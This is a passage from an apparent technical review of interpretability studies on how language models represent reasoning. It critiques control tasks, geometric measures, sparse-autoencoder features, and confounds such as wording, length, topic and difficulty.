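Each word must keep the same random label every time it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task more loosely as random labels for the inputs. If each occurrence gets its own coin toss, no rule carries over from training to test data, and both probes in the example score about 50 per cent on the control task. The selectivities become 40 and 43 points, so the network looks better, but the comparison no longer measures memorising.

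Even with the right labels, low selectivity can have causes other than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Another test in the same paper suggested that the probe was selective. Hidden states help with random labels because they contain the identity of the word. The researchers attribute the conflict between the two results to the assumption, on which control tasks are based, that hidden states cannot help.

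*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so context is useless and a lookup table is the best possible model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the states. A probe that has to memorise many separate cases gets a worse score, without the need for a control task.

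High selectivity also leaves other confounds in place. If additions tend to come early in a solution and multiplications late, a probe can use position in the text to tell them apart and still have high selectivity, because it does badly on random word labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed a control for this problem. Their probes predict whether copying a chain-of-thought state into an answer-only run will lead the model to the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so they shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. The control probe can still learn that early states do better, but not which of the states at a position succeed.

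The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes' mean AUCs were 0.84 and 0.80, so the control averaged about 0.55 for both models, which means position accounts for little of the probes' success. The same design works for other confounds. For example, shuffling labels among solutions of similar length would test how much a correctness probe gains from length.

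### Controls that could not have failed

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, used four controls, but two of them could not have contradicted the results. The paths here run across layers. At each layer, the researchers average the states of all tokens in a short prompt, and they define curvature as the average angle between one layer's movement and the next. They measured it for 30 prompts in each of five families. Four of the families had these average curvatures, in radians:

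| Prompt family | Example | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama 1.1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical variations | "a large gray cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Words from a category | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

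They suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation. They also report that words from the same category draw together in later layers, and that the similarity between neighbouring layers passes through three phases. The controls gave these results:

- **Random category labels.** The measure of how tightly categories cluster fell from peaks of 0.41 to 0.58 to between 0.02 and 0.03.
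- **Untrained weights.** Differences in curvature between families fell below 0.05 radians, and the three phases disappeared.
- **Shuffled layers.** The steady rise in clustering with depth disappeared.
- **Other projections.** The three phases remained when the researchers plotted the states with different methods.

Shuffling the layers would destroy any steady rise, whatever its cause. Changing the projection could not affect the three phases, because Pandey and colleagues calculate similarity in the full space and use projections only for pictures. The random labels were a real test of word meaning, namely whether "cat" lies closer to "eagle" than to "grief". Only the comparison with the untrained network tests the claim about reasoning, and it shows that the difference in curvature depends on training.

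None of the four controls holds prompt length fixed. The reasoning prompts are full sentences, while the lexical variations are noun phrases such as "cat" and "the cat". A trained model may process a sentence differently from a phrase even when there is nothing to infer. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since single words such as "eagle" have more curvature than longer phrases such as "a large gray cat". The same comparison counts against complexity as the explanation, because neither prompt requires reasoning, yet "eagle" has almost twice the curvature of "a large gray cat".

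A closer control would change the reasoning but keep almost all the words. One of the prompts states that A is greater than B and that B is greater than C, and the model has to say how A compares with C. Changing the first premise to "A is greater than C" puts the answer in the prompt without changing its length. If curvature stayed near 0.78, the inference would not be its cause.

The published numbers also need checking. The plot caption for a fifth family, ambiguous words, mentions "mock data" and gives a ratio of 6.5, while the text gives 5.6 for GPT-2. Pandey and colleagues would need to clarify which values come from real models.

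### Reasoning against factual recall

Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, did measure a non-reasoning condition. The study compares 13 reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic and syllogisms, with 6 tasks of factual recall, in 11 models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each text, Liu computes the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of the matrix of hidden states, which measure how far the states extend along each principal direction, and fits

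$$\sigma_k\propto k^{-\alpha}.$$

A high $\alpha$ means that a few directions dominate. In Liu's results, $\alpha$ is significantly lower for reasoning in seven of the 11 models. Liu reports nine, but that count includes two models in which $\alpha$ is significantly higher for reasoning.

The reasoning prompts are much longer than the factual ones, with 46 to 71 tokens against 7 to 10 in the examples for which Liu gives token counts. Length affects the fitted $\alpha$ because a text of $T$ tokens has at most $T$ nonzero singular values, and the fit uses all of them. If the largest is 20 times each of the others, the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.94 for 10 tokens and 0.23 for 50, so the longer text looks more "distributed" although its states have the same structure.

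Liu also compared the responses alone, without the prompts. The table shows $\alpha$ for reasoning minus $\alpha$ for factual recall:

| Model | Full text | Response only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.219 | +0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.318 | +0.301 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.464 | +0.221 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | +0.121 | +0.291 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | −0.291 | −0.318 |

Without the prompts, the sign of the effect changes in all three Qwen base models, and across all 11 models $\alpha$ is lower for reasoning in five and higher in six. Liu's second main finding, that instruction tuning reverses the effect, is based on the difference between −0.318 and +0.121 for the two 3B models. In the responses alone, the values for these models are +0.301 and +0.291, so on average there is no reversal.

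The main table has one column labeled reasoning and one labeled factual recall, but they probably contain response and prompt averages instead. The difference between the columns matches the reported shift from prompt to response to within 0.001 in all 11 models. The underlying averages therefore don't establish whether reasoning differs from factual recall.

Liu reports that $\alpha$ predicts whether Qwen2.5-7B will answer correctly with an AUC of 1.000, on 200 problems of which the model solved 65 per cent. The AUC is already 0.937 at layer 0, where each state still depends mostly on its own token, so most of the prediction probably comes from the text. Response length could predict correctness, because Liu capped responses at 200 tokens and a response that reached the cap before giving an answer would count as wrong. The type of problem could too. If the model solves most two-step sums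 and fails most four-step ones, recognising the template is enough. Liu says the prediction comes before the final answer, but does not describe removing the answer from the response.

On 40 problems of new types, the AUC was 0.600. The model solved 20 of them, and with that split an uninformative predictor would score at least this high about one time in seven. It is also unclear whether correct solutions have a lower or higher $\alpha$. Liu says $\alpha$ predicts correctness because it is lower in correct solutions, but on the new problems its average at the last layer was higher in correct solutions (0.728) than in incorrect ones (0.684).

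*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports more believable results from the geometry of paths in three models. The researchers kept all solutions to the same question together in either the training set or the test set, and obtained AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 from full responses. The AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.88 when they used exactly 64 tokens from every response, so length does not account for them. But most of the 86 questions had only correct or only incorrect solutions, so the predictor may partly be detecting which questions are easy.

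### When the control also reasons

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that large models can reason across filler tokens. These tokens may therefore not work as a reasoning-free control, even though they add positions without adding visible reasoning. The authors placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Kimi K2.

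To find out what the model computes at the filler positions, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to each state at an earlier layer to get a ranking of tokens. They subtracted the average across examples and summed the scores over positions and layers. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the value of an intermediate variable was among the top two numbers 82 per cent of the time. The prompt did not contain this value, and the model never wrote it.

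The model's answer also depends on the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues paired problems that had the same arithmetic but different hidden values. In one problem of each pair, they replaced the vectors that later tokens read from the filler with the corresponding vectors from the other problem. The other problem's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's predictions, but the model gave that answer in just 6 per cent of cases, so the filler carries only part of the information that determines the answer.

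If a researcher compared a chain of thought with filler in such a model and found the same geometry, they couldn't conclude that the geometry is unrelated to reasoning, because both conditions may involve reasoning. Comparing with a direct answer has the same problem. Even without filler, DeepSeek V3 goes through the same intermediate values in one pass through its layers at the answer position.

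Checking whether filler improves accuracy is useful but not sufficient. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two remembered facts, such as two atomic numbers, filler raised its accuracy by only three points. Even when its answer was wrong, both facts could be read from the filler, but their sum could not. The effect also varies between models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on a letter puzzle and not at all on addition. Brauer and colleagues did not test models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the sizes used in most studies of geometry.

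Filler placed before the question would be a safer control, because states at those positions cannot contain any computation on a question that has not yet appeared. Brauer and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from filler placed there.

### Subtracting, removing or comparing

With a suitable control, a researcher still has to decide how to take it into account. The simplest method subtracts the control's average state $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ from every reasoning state. A stronger one also removes the $k$ directions in which the control states vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the remainder is

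$$\mathbf{h}'=(I-UU^{\top})(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_c).$$

A third method compares the two whole distributions without changing the states. The *energy distance* is twice the average distance between points in different groups, minus the average distance within each group (counting each point's zero distance to itself). It is zero only if the distributions are the same.

The three methods can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose that the control states are (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so that their average is (0, 0) and they vary only along the first axis. Here are three possible pairs of reasoning states:

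| Reasoning states | Difference in averages | Left after removing the first axis | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (5, 0) | (3, 0) | Nothing | 3.0 |
| (−6, 0) and (6, 0) | None | Nothing | 4.0 |
| (−2, 1) and (2, −1) | None | 1 and −1 on the second axis | 0.9 |

Subtracting the average detects only the first case, a shift. Removing the control's direction detects only the third, where reasoning uses a new direction. The energy distance detects all three, but it would respond the same way to a difference in wording or length, so it depends most on a well-matched control. A linear probe would not be a good substitute, because no straight line separates the two groups in the second or third case.

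Subtracting an average doesn't help with claims about dimension. It moves every state by the same amount, so the distances between states stay the same, and so do TwoNN, PCA90 and directness. Removing the control's directions does change these statistics, but part of the change comes from the removal itself. A set of 500 control states can span 499 directions. Removing all of them from a space of 3,584 dimensions would remove 14 per cent of the variance of pure noise, and more from real states that share directions with the control. If the control also contains reasoning, as filler can, the removed directions may include those that represent the intermediate results.

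Subtraction can also remove useful information. When Brauer and colleagues subtracted average token scores, this removed formatting symbols, but it could also suppress the correct numbers when the filler was a counting sequence. To test whether reasoning has an unusually low dimension, it is safer to leave both sets of states unchanged and estimate the dimension of each with the same estimator, layer, number of solutions and number of tokens per solution.

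## Is it reasoning that is measured, or the wording of reasoning?

Chains of thought contain words that direct answers mostly lack, such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". Hidden states at these words differ from those at other words, so a comparison of the two kinds of text will find a difference even if they differ only in vocabulary. The difference can appear in a probe, a principal direction or a dimension estimate. Most of the general controls let the wording vary, so researchers also need controls that hold it fixed.

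### Features that respond to a few inserted words

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call each direction a *feature*, and its *activation* is the amount of that direction in a given state.

A common way to look for reasoning features is to pick those that activate more on chains of thought than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features deserve the name. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

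- It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing the logic.

They ran six open-weight models over 64-token passages from two collections of chains of thought, one on hard math problems and one on general questions, and from a large collection of web text. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each passage and calculated the effect size known as Cohen's $d$:

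$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average over passages and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates.

For each candidate, they listed the tokens on which it activated most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering two common word pairs through the passage, and kept the strongest effect. They counted a $d$ of at least 0.2 as an effect and at least 0.8 as a large one. If activations were normally distributed, a passage with the insertion would have a higher activation than one without it 56 per cent of the time at $d=0.2$ and 71 per cent at $d=0.8$.

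| Model | Configurations | Candidates with any effect | Candidates with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 6 | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 43–56% | 1–2% |

Two more configurations, which ranked the features of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct by other measures, bring the total to 22. Across all 22, between 43 and 96 per cent of candidates show at least a small effect. Ma and colleagues give this range as 45 to 90 per cent, but their figures cover only the 14 configurations in the first three rows. In those 14 main configurations, an average of 74 per cent of candidates show some effect and 44 per cent show a large one. Large effects are rare in the Gemma 2 models, so single words explain much less there.

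Keeping the best of eight insertions hardly inflates these figures. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so fewer than one feature in a hundred would exceed 0.2 by chance alone.

The size of the response is less clear. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, the insertions raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 found on math reasoning, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 found on reasoning text, so a few very large activations evidently dominate the means.

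The candidate features also depend heavily on which reasoning dataset is used. In the Gemma 3 models, the math problems and the general questions shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. One would expect more overlap if the method found features of reasoning in general.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that did not respond to inserted words might still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these features in each configuration. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, guess each feature's pattern and write two kinds of test text. The first was non-reasoning text that followed the pattern, which counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half the highest value seen on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, which counted as a false negative if the activation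 fell below 5 per cent of that highest value.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 117 from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. One feature, for example, seemed to detect a statement of purpose followed by words such as "first", "then" and "need to", and it activated on directions for tourists walking to a ruined temple.

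The search could reject a good feature, since Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind. But for three quarters of the features, it needed at most two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. A feature that misfired on one text in ten would produce three errors of a given kind in ten attempts only about 7 per cent of the time, so most of these features probably fail often.

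However, some of the test texts are debatable. One paraphrase turned a passage about how to approach a question on AI research into a statement about current trends, which removed the reasoning as well as the wording. Some of the supposed non-reasoning texts describe planning, such as how to organise a review of a novel. Ma and colleagues also do not show that any feature, even one built for the purpose, could pass their tests.

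They also amplified three of the candidate features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and describe the effect on benchmark scores as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 20.2 and 13.6 per cent. The lowest score is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the output in general and is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

### Why a sparse autoencoder may keep the cue and lose the rest

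Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for these results. Suppose that a reasoning state $\mathbf{h}$ has a cue of size $a$ along one fixed direction, such as the direction for "wait", and a second part of typical size $b$ that varies at random over $m$ other directions. The second part stands for the many ways of carrying out and phrasing the same reasoning. The autoencoder chooses the coefficients $\mathbf{z}$ that minimise

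$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-W\mathbf{z}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions and $\lambda$ is the penalty for using them. If the directions are perpendicular, the best solution moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to exactly zero. The cue is a single large coefficient, so it survives. The second part consists of $m$ coefficients of typical size $b/\sqrt{m}$, and most of them fall below the cut-off when $m$ is large.

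With $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the cue and the second part start out equally large. The autoencoder keeps 81 per cent of the cue's squared size, but only about 15 per cent of the second part's if that part is spread over 100 directions, and about 0.02 per cent if it is spread over 1,000.

The argument assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning states share, because the second part averages to zero. If reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the autoencoder would keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The theory therefore explains how a cue could displace reasoning that is spread over many directions, but does not show that reasoning is spread this way.

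It also explains why a negative result about single features does not show whether subspaces or trajectories capture reasoning. A distance between whole states has no penalty for using many directions, so it would include all of the second part. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread across many features or represented nonlinearly. But a statistic that includes every direction also includes the cues, and a trajectory through a chain of thought includes the state at every "wait". Subspaces and trajectories therefore need their own wording controls.

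### The same word in different operations

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* provides some of the evidence that hidden states reflect more than the current word. The researchers had GPT-5 divide correct math solutions into passages and label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. GPT-5's labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 64 of the 84 passages checked. They then trained probes to recognise each operation and compared them with classifiers that were given only a passage's position in the solution or only its words. The table gives the AUC averaged over operations, with hidden states averaged over each passage.

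| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

A classifier that uses only vocabulary achieves much of the performance, and hidden states add 0.04 to 0.10 to the score. However, hidden states also depend on word order and the text before the passage, which the word classifier ignores. A text classifier given the same preceding text might perform as well as the hidden states.

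Two further tests make vocabulary less useful to the probe. In the first, the researchers compared each passage with one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. For all eight operations, the median probe score was closer to that of the passage with the same operation. The difference was statistically clear for five, but not for recall, algebra or arithmetic. In the second test, they selected passages with words typical of a different operation, and the AUC was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. Those passages could also contain words typical of their own operation, so the probe may still have used vocabulary.

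To hold the word itself fixed, the researchers then compared Qwen3-8B's states at common words such as "the", "of" and "so" when these occurred in different operations. The states from two operations were mixed in early layers, separated in the middle and later layers, and became more mixed again at the end. The paper shows this in plots, without a measure of how far the groups separate.

The surrounding words could explain this separation, even though the identity of the current word cannot. Through attention, the state at a "the" shortly after "therefore" may contain some information about "therefore". Ruling this out would require passages whose neighbouring words also match.

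To test the role of earlier text more directly, the researchers prevented the first token of each passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, without changing the text. The probe's score for the correct operation fell by 0.44 on average, with significant drops for five of the eight operations. Blocking a random earlier stretch generally had a smaller effect. The model's state at the start of an operation therefore depends on the text just before it, but the dependence may be on wording, since some phrases regularly precede a calculation. Rewording those 30 tokens while keeping their content would separate the effect of wording from that of content.

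The control experiment repeated the intervention on passages from a Harry Potter novel, with labels such as question, response and speculation. The score changed by only +0.04, which was not significant. But the probe for these labels had an average AUC of 0.55 across layers, compared with 0.94 for the reasoning probe, so it was already near chance and its accuracy had little room to fall. A non-reasoning task on which the probe was equally accurate would make a stronger control.

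### Removing the cue, or leaving only the cue

Another approach is to rewrite the text so that the cue and the reasoning no longer occur together. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but describes no backtracking.

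Researchers trained several sparse autoencoders on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Two were baselines that reconstruct the model's state at each token. Another, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average state over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five relations, including backtracking, planning and induction, they selected one feature and fixed its detection threshold before testing it on rewritten passages.

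Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 per cent of the backtracking passages, while the features from both baselines detected less than 5 per cent. One of those baselines had the best overall detection rate on the original passages. A high score on natural chains of thought can therefore come from a feature that depends almost entirely on cues. Wang and colleagues also tested passages that kept the cues but not the reasoning, and report that Mean-Chunk rejected them well. Averaging may help because a single "wait" contributes only one sixty-fourth of the average state in a 64-token passage.

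These results suggest that the failures Ma and colleagues found may partly come from training autoencoders on one token at a time. But the 66 per cent figure is for one of five relations in one layer of one model, and the feature still misses a third of the passages. The rewrites were also fixed in advance, whereas Gemini could adapt its counterexamples to each feature. Running the adaptive search on the Mean-Chunk feature would be a harder test, and could show whether any feature can pass it.

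### Matching the tokens exactly

Rewriting a text usually changes its length and vocabulary, both of which affect geometric statistics. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) used tighter controls on multiple-choice prompts. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof calculated the *effective rank* of the states across token positions. This is the number of directions in use, $e^S$, where $S$ is Skean and colleagues' entropy calculated after subtracting the prompt's average state. In 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the layers and then rose. Eliasof interprets this as the model compressing the prompt and then comparing the options.

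One control changed the instruction from selecting an answer to inspecting the text and kept every other token the same. The low-rank region stayed in nearly the same layers, so the act of selecting does not explain it. A second control compared reversing a relation with renaming the people or things involved, at exactly equal token counts. In both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the relation changed the late-layer covariance between parts of the prompt more than renaming did, so this covariance responded to the relation. Neither change moved the low-rank region.

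The same idea can be applied to a short piece of reasoning. Suppose that each word and full stop is one token, and that the embeddings of different tokens are perpendicular and equally long. The effective rank of the embeddings then follows from the word counts alone:

| Text | Tokens | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer: "Tom is older than Sue." | 6 | 5.0 |
| Valid: "Tom is older than Ann. Ann is older than Sue. So Tom is older than Sue." | 19 | 6.7 |
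| Renamed: "Tom is older than Sue. Sue is older than Ann. So Tom is older than Ann." | 19 | 6.7 |
| Invalid: "Tom is older than Sue. Ann is older than Sue. So Tom is older than Ann." | 19 | 6.7 |
| Any text of 19 different tokens | 19 | 18.0 |

The valid argument seems to use more directions than the direct answer, but far fewer than a text of equal length that never repeats a word. Both differences exist before the model has computed anything, so matching the token count alone is not enough.

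The valid, renamed and invalid texts contain the same words the same number of times, with "So" in the same place. Their effective ranks are therefore identical at the embeddings, whatever the embeddings are, if the model does not add position information to them. The valid and invalid texts also have the same first and last tokens and the same pairs of neighbouring words, so their embedding paths are equally direct. Any difference at a later layer must come from how the model combines the words.

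A researcher would run a model over a few hundred such sets, with different names and relations, and compare the effective ranks at a layer chosen in advance. Suppose the averages were 5.9 for the valid texts, 5.8 for the renamed ones and 5.2 for the invalid ones. Renaming would then lower the average by about 0.1, and the gap of 0.7 between valid and invalid texts could not come from vocabulary or length.

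That gap could still come from surprise at the last name in the invalid text. Stopping just before that name avoids this. The invalid text should then be compared with the renamed one, because the two contain the same words up to that point. The names also repeat in different places, so the sets should include both orders of the premises. Otherwise, a model that only tracked repeated names could produce the same result.

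## Can reasoning be separated from subject matter, difficulty and correctness?

Sets of problems can differ in more than wording. Legal and mathematical problems differ in subject, hard problems have longer solutions than easy ones, and correct solutions come mostly from easy problems. A geometric difference between two sets may come from any of these properties rather than from the reasoning.

### The same argument about weather and about finance

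Zhou and colleagues tried to separate logic from subject matter by using the same arguments with different topics. GPT-5 produced 30 abstract arguments in logical symbols, then rewrote each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, for a total of about 2,400 texts. A step of the form "if A, then B" became a sentence about moisture and thunderclouds in one text and about a firm's ability to pay interest in another.

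Zhou and colleagues ran six models over these texts and compared three properties. *Position* is the average state of each step, *velocity* is the change in that average from one step to the next, and *curvature* is the Menger curvature over three consecutive steps. The table gives the range of average similarities across the six models. Similarities are cosines for position and velocity, and correlations for curvature.

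| The texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.21–0.44 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.46–0.58 |
| Topic | 0.24–0.46 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Language | 0.74–0.89 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.12–0.17 |

They conclude that topic and language dominate the states' positions, while logic governs how the states move. The evidence on positions is clear only for language, since sharing a topic raises similarity by at most 0.04 more than sharing a logic does. The similarities for topic and logic may also come largely from language. If the averages cover all pairs of texts, about a quarter of the pairs that share a topic or a logic also share a language. In Qwen3 0.6B, texts in the same language have a similarity of 0.85, so these pairs alone would contribute about 0.20 to each average, out of 0.30 for topic and 0.26 for logic.

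Language and topic have less influence on velocity because subtraction removes whatever stays constant. Suppose that the average state of step $t$ is

$$\mathbf{y}_t=\mathbf{a}_{\text{language}}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{topic}}+\mathbf{c}_t.$$

Then $\mathbf{y}_{t+1}-\mathbf{y}_t=\mathbf{c}_{t+1}-\mathbf{c}_t$, because the language and topic terms cancel. The difference still contains everything that changes from step to step, including not only the step's role in the argument but also the length and form of its sentence.

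Texts with the same logic share many of these visible features. The prompt required GPT-5 to keep the number and order of the steps and to begin each step with its number in brackets. In a published nine-step example, general rules come first, then facts, then conclusions. The sixth step cites "[1] and [5]" in both the weather and finance texts, in English and in German.

Sentence lengths also tend to match. These are the word counts of the English versions of that example, without the opening step numbers:

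| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 9 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Finance | 18 | 19 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 20 |

The two rows have a correlation of 0.57, about the same as the curvature similarity between texts with the same logic. One pair of texts is weak evidence, but sentence length could plausibly affect curvature. Averaging over more tokens reduces noise, so the points for long sentences lie closer together, which raises the curvature. If token states scattered independently around one centre, three consecutive sentences of 20 tokens would have twice the curvature of three sentences of 5 tokens. Texts with matching sentence lengths would then have similar curvature profiles even if the logic had no effect on the model's states.

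Texts with the same logic also always have the same number of steps. If the 30 arguments are spread evenly over the possible lengths of 8 to 16 steps, only about one in twelve pairs with different logic would have the same number. The paper doesn't describe how it aligns texts of different lengths, and the alignment could lower the similarities for topic and language.

As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences and ran Qwen3 0.6B on the shuffled texts. For texts with the same logic, velocity similarity fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and curvature similarity from 0.53 to 0.02, while position similarity stayed about the same. Velocity and curvature similarity therefore depend on sentence order. But if each text had its own random order, the third sentence of one text no longer corresponded to the third sentence of another, so the sentences' lengths and forms stopped matching too.

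A better baseline would put the sentences of all texts with the same logic into the same wrong order. The sentences would still match in length and form, but conclusions would come before their premises. If the similarities stayed near 0.17 and 0.53, the shared template would be enough to explain them. The test would be stricter if it also removed references to earlier steps and compared only texts that differ in both topic and language.

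### Law, science, code and mathematics

Anderson compares whole domains instead of matched arguments. For states at the last prompt token, the intrinsic dimension stays at about 20 to 25 across domains (15 to 25 in one passage), but the overall linear dimension, $d_{95}$, varies much more. Anderson also divides this overall $d_{95}$ by the median $d_{95}$ of the states along a single solution, and treats a high ratio as a sign of a "tangled" manifold.

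| Domain | Problems | $d_{95}$, 8B | $d_{95}$, 70B | Ratio, 8B | Ratio, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (Supreme Court opinions) | 5,000 | 501 | 274 | 9.82 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,473 | 501 | 501 | 9.82 | 9.82 |
| Science (GPQA) | 500 | 237 | 235 | 4.65 | 1.03 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 164 | 115 | 92 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

From these numbers Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallizes" in the larger model, while scientific and mathematical reasoning keep the same geometry.

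The repeated values suggest another explanation, which is that the program capped the number of principal components it computed. Dividing each $d_{95}$ by its ratio gives the dimension along a single solution, which is 51 in four of the eight conditions (law, mathematics and science in the 8B model, and mathematics in the 70B model). A program that computed at most 50 components per solution, and at most 500 for the whole set, could return 51 and 501 whenever those components explained less than 95 per cent of the variance. The value 501 would then mean "more than 500", and the table would not show any change in the dimension for mathematics above that limit.

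The "untangling" of law would also be doubtful. The ratio falls from 9.82 to 0.98 mostly because the dimension along a single solution rises from 51 to about 280, and partly because $d_{95}$ falls. That rise could come from lifting the limit between runs. Anderson's discussion gives a ratio of about 1.1 for the 8B model, which is hard to reconcile with 9.82. Resolving this would require checking the code.

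The number of problems also affects the comparison between domains. With 164 programming problems, $d_{95}$ cannot exceed 163, and with 500 science questions it cannot exceed 499. The domains with the fewest problems have the lowest dimensions, but this could happen even if all four had the same geometry. Drawing 164 problems from each domain would give them all the same upper limit. The steady intrinsic dimension is only weak evidence of a common structure, because the usual estimators are poor at distinguishing ten dimensions from twenty.

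The tasks and answer formats also differ. In the legal task, the model sorts a Supreme Court opinion into one of 14 areas, such as criminal procedure or civil rights. It could do this by recognising the subject, without following a legal argument. In the mathematics task, the model must give a number after "Final:", and in the programming task it must complete a function.

The answer format could also affect Anderson's *alignment* score, which measures whether solutions move in a common direction from the last prompt token to the last generated one. Completed solutions are likely to end on similar tokens, but a solution cut off at the 512-token limit ends on an arbitrary word. Alignment for law rises from 0.72 in the 8B model to 0.94 in the 70B model, which could be just because the larger model finishes more of its answers within the limit.

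The smaller model is Llama 3 and the larger one Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size. Llama 3.1 accepts much longer prompts, which could matter more for Supreme Court opinions than for short word problems. Anderson acknowledges that the datasets differ in size, difficulty and answer format. The design can't separate the effects of these differences because they all change with the domain. Using Llama 3.1 at both sizes, the same number of problems per domain and multiple-choice answers throughout would remove several of the differences.

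### What makes a problem hard?

Researchers need a measure of difficulty before they can hold it constant, and the available measures have different weaknesses:

| Measure | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | Levels 1 to 5 in MATH; Codeforces ratings | Does not depend on any model's answers | People and models may struggle with different problems |
| Structure | Number of clauses in a logic problem | The researcher can set it exactly | More clauses also make the prompt longer |
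| Success rate | Share of attempts that many models get right | Reflects what models find hard | Depends on the models and the scoring |
| Solution length | Tokens in the chain of thought | Needs no correct answer | Also reflects wordiness |

Gjølbye and colleagues use success rates, which they turn into a scale with the *Rasch model*. Psychologists use this model for exams, where it estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test takers are 32 language models. The probability that model $j$ solves problem $i$ depends only on the difference between the model's ability $\theta_j$ and the problem's difficulty $b_i$:

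$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}.$$

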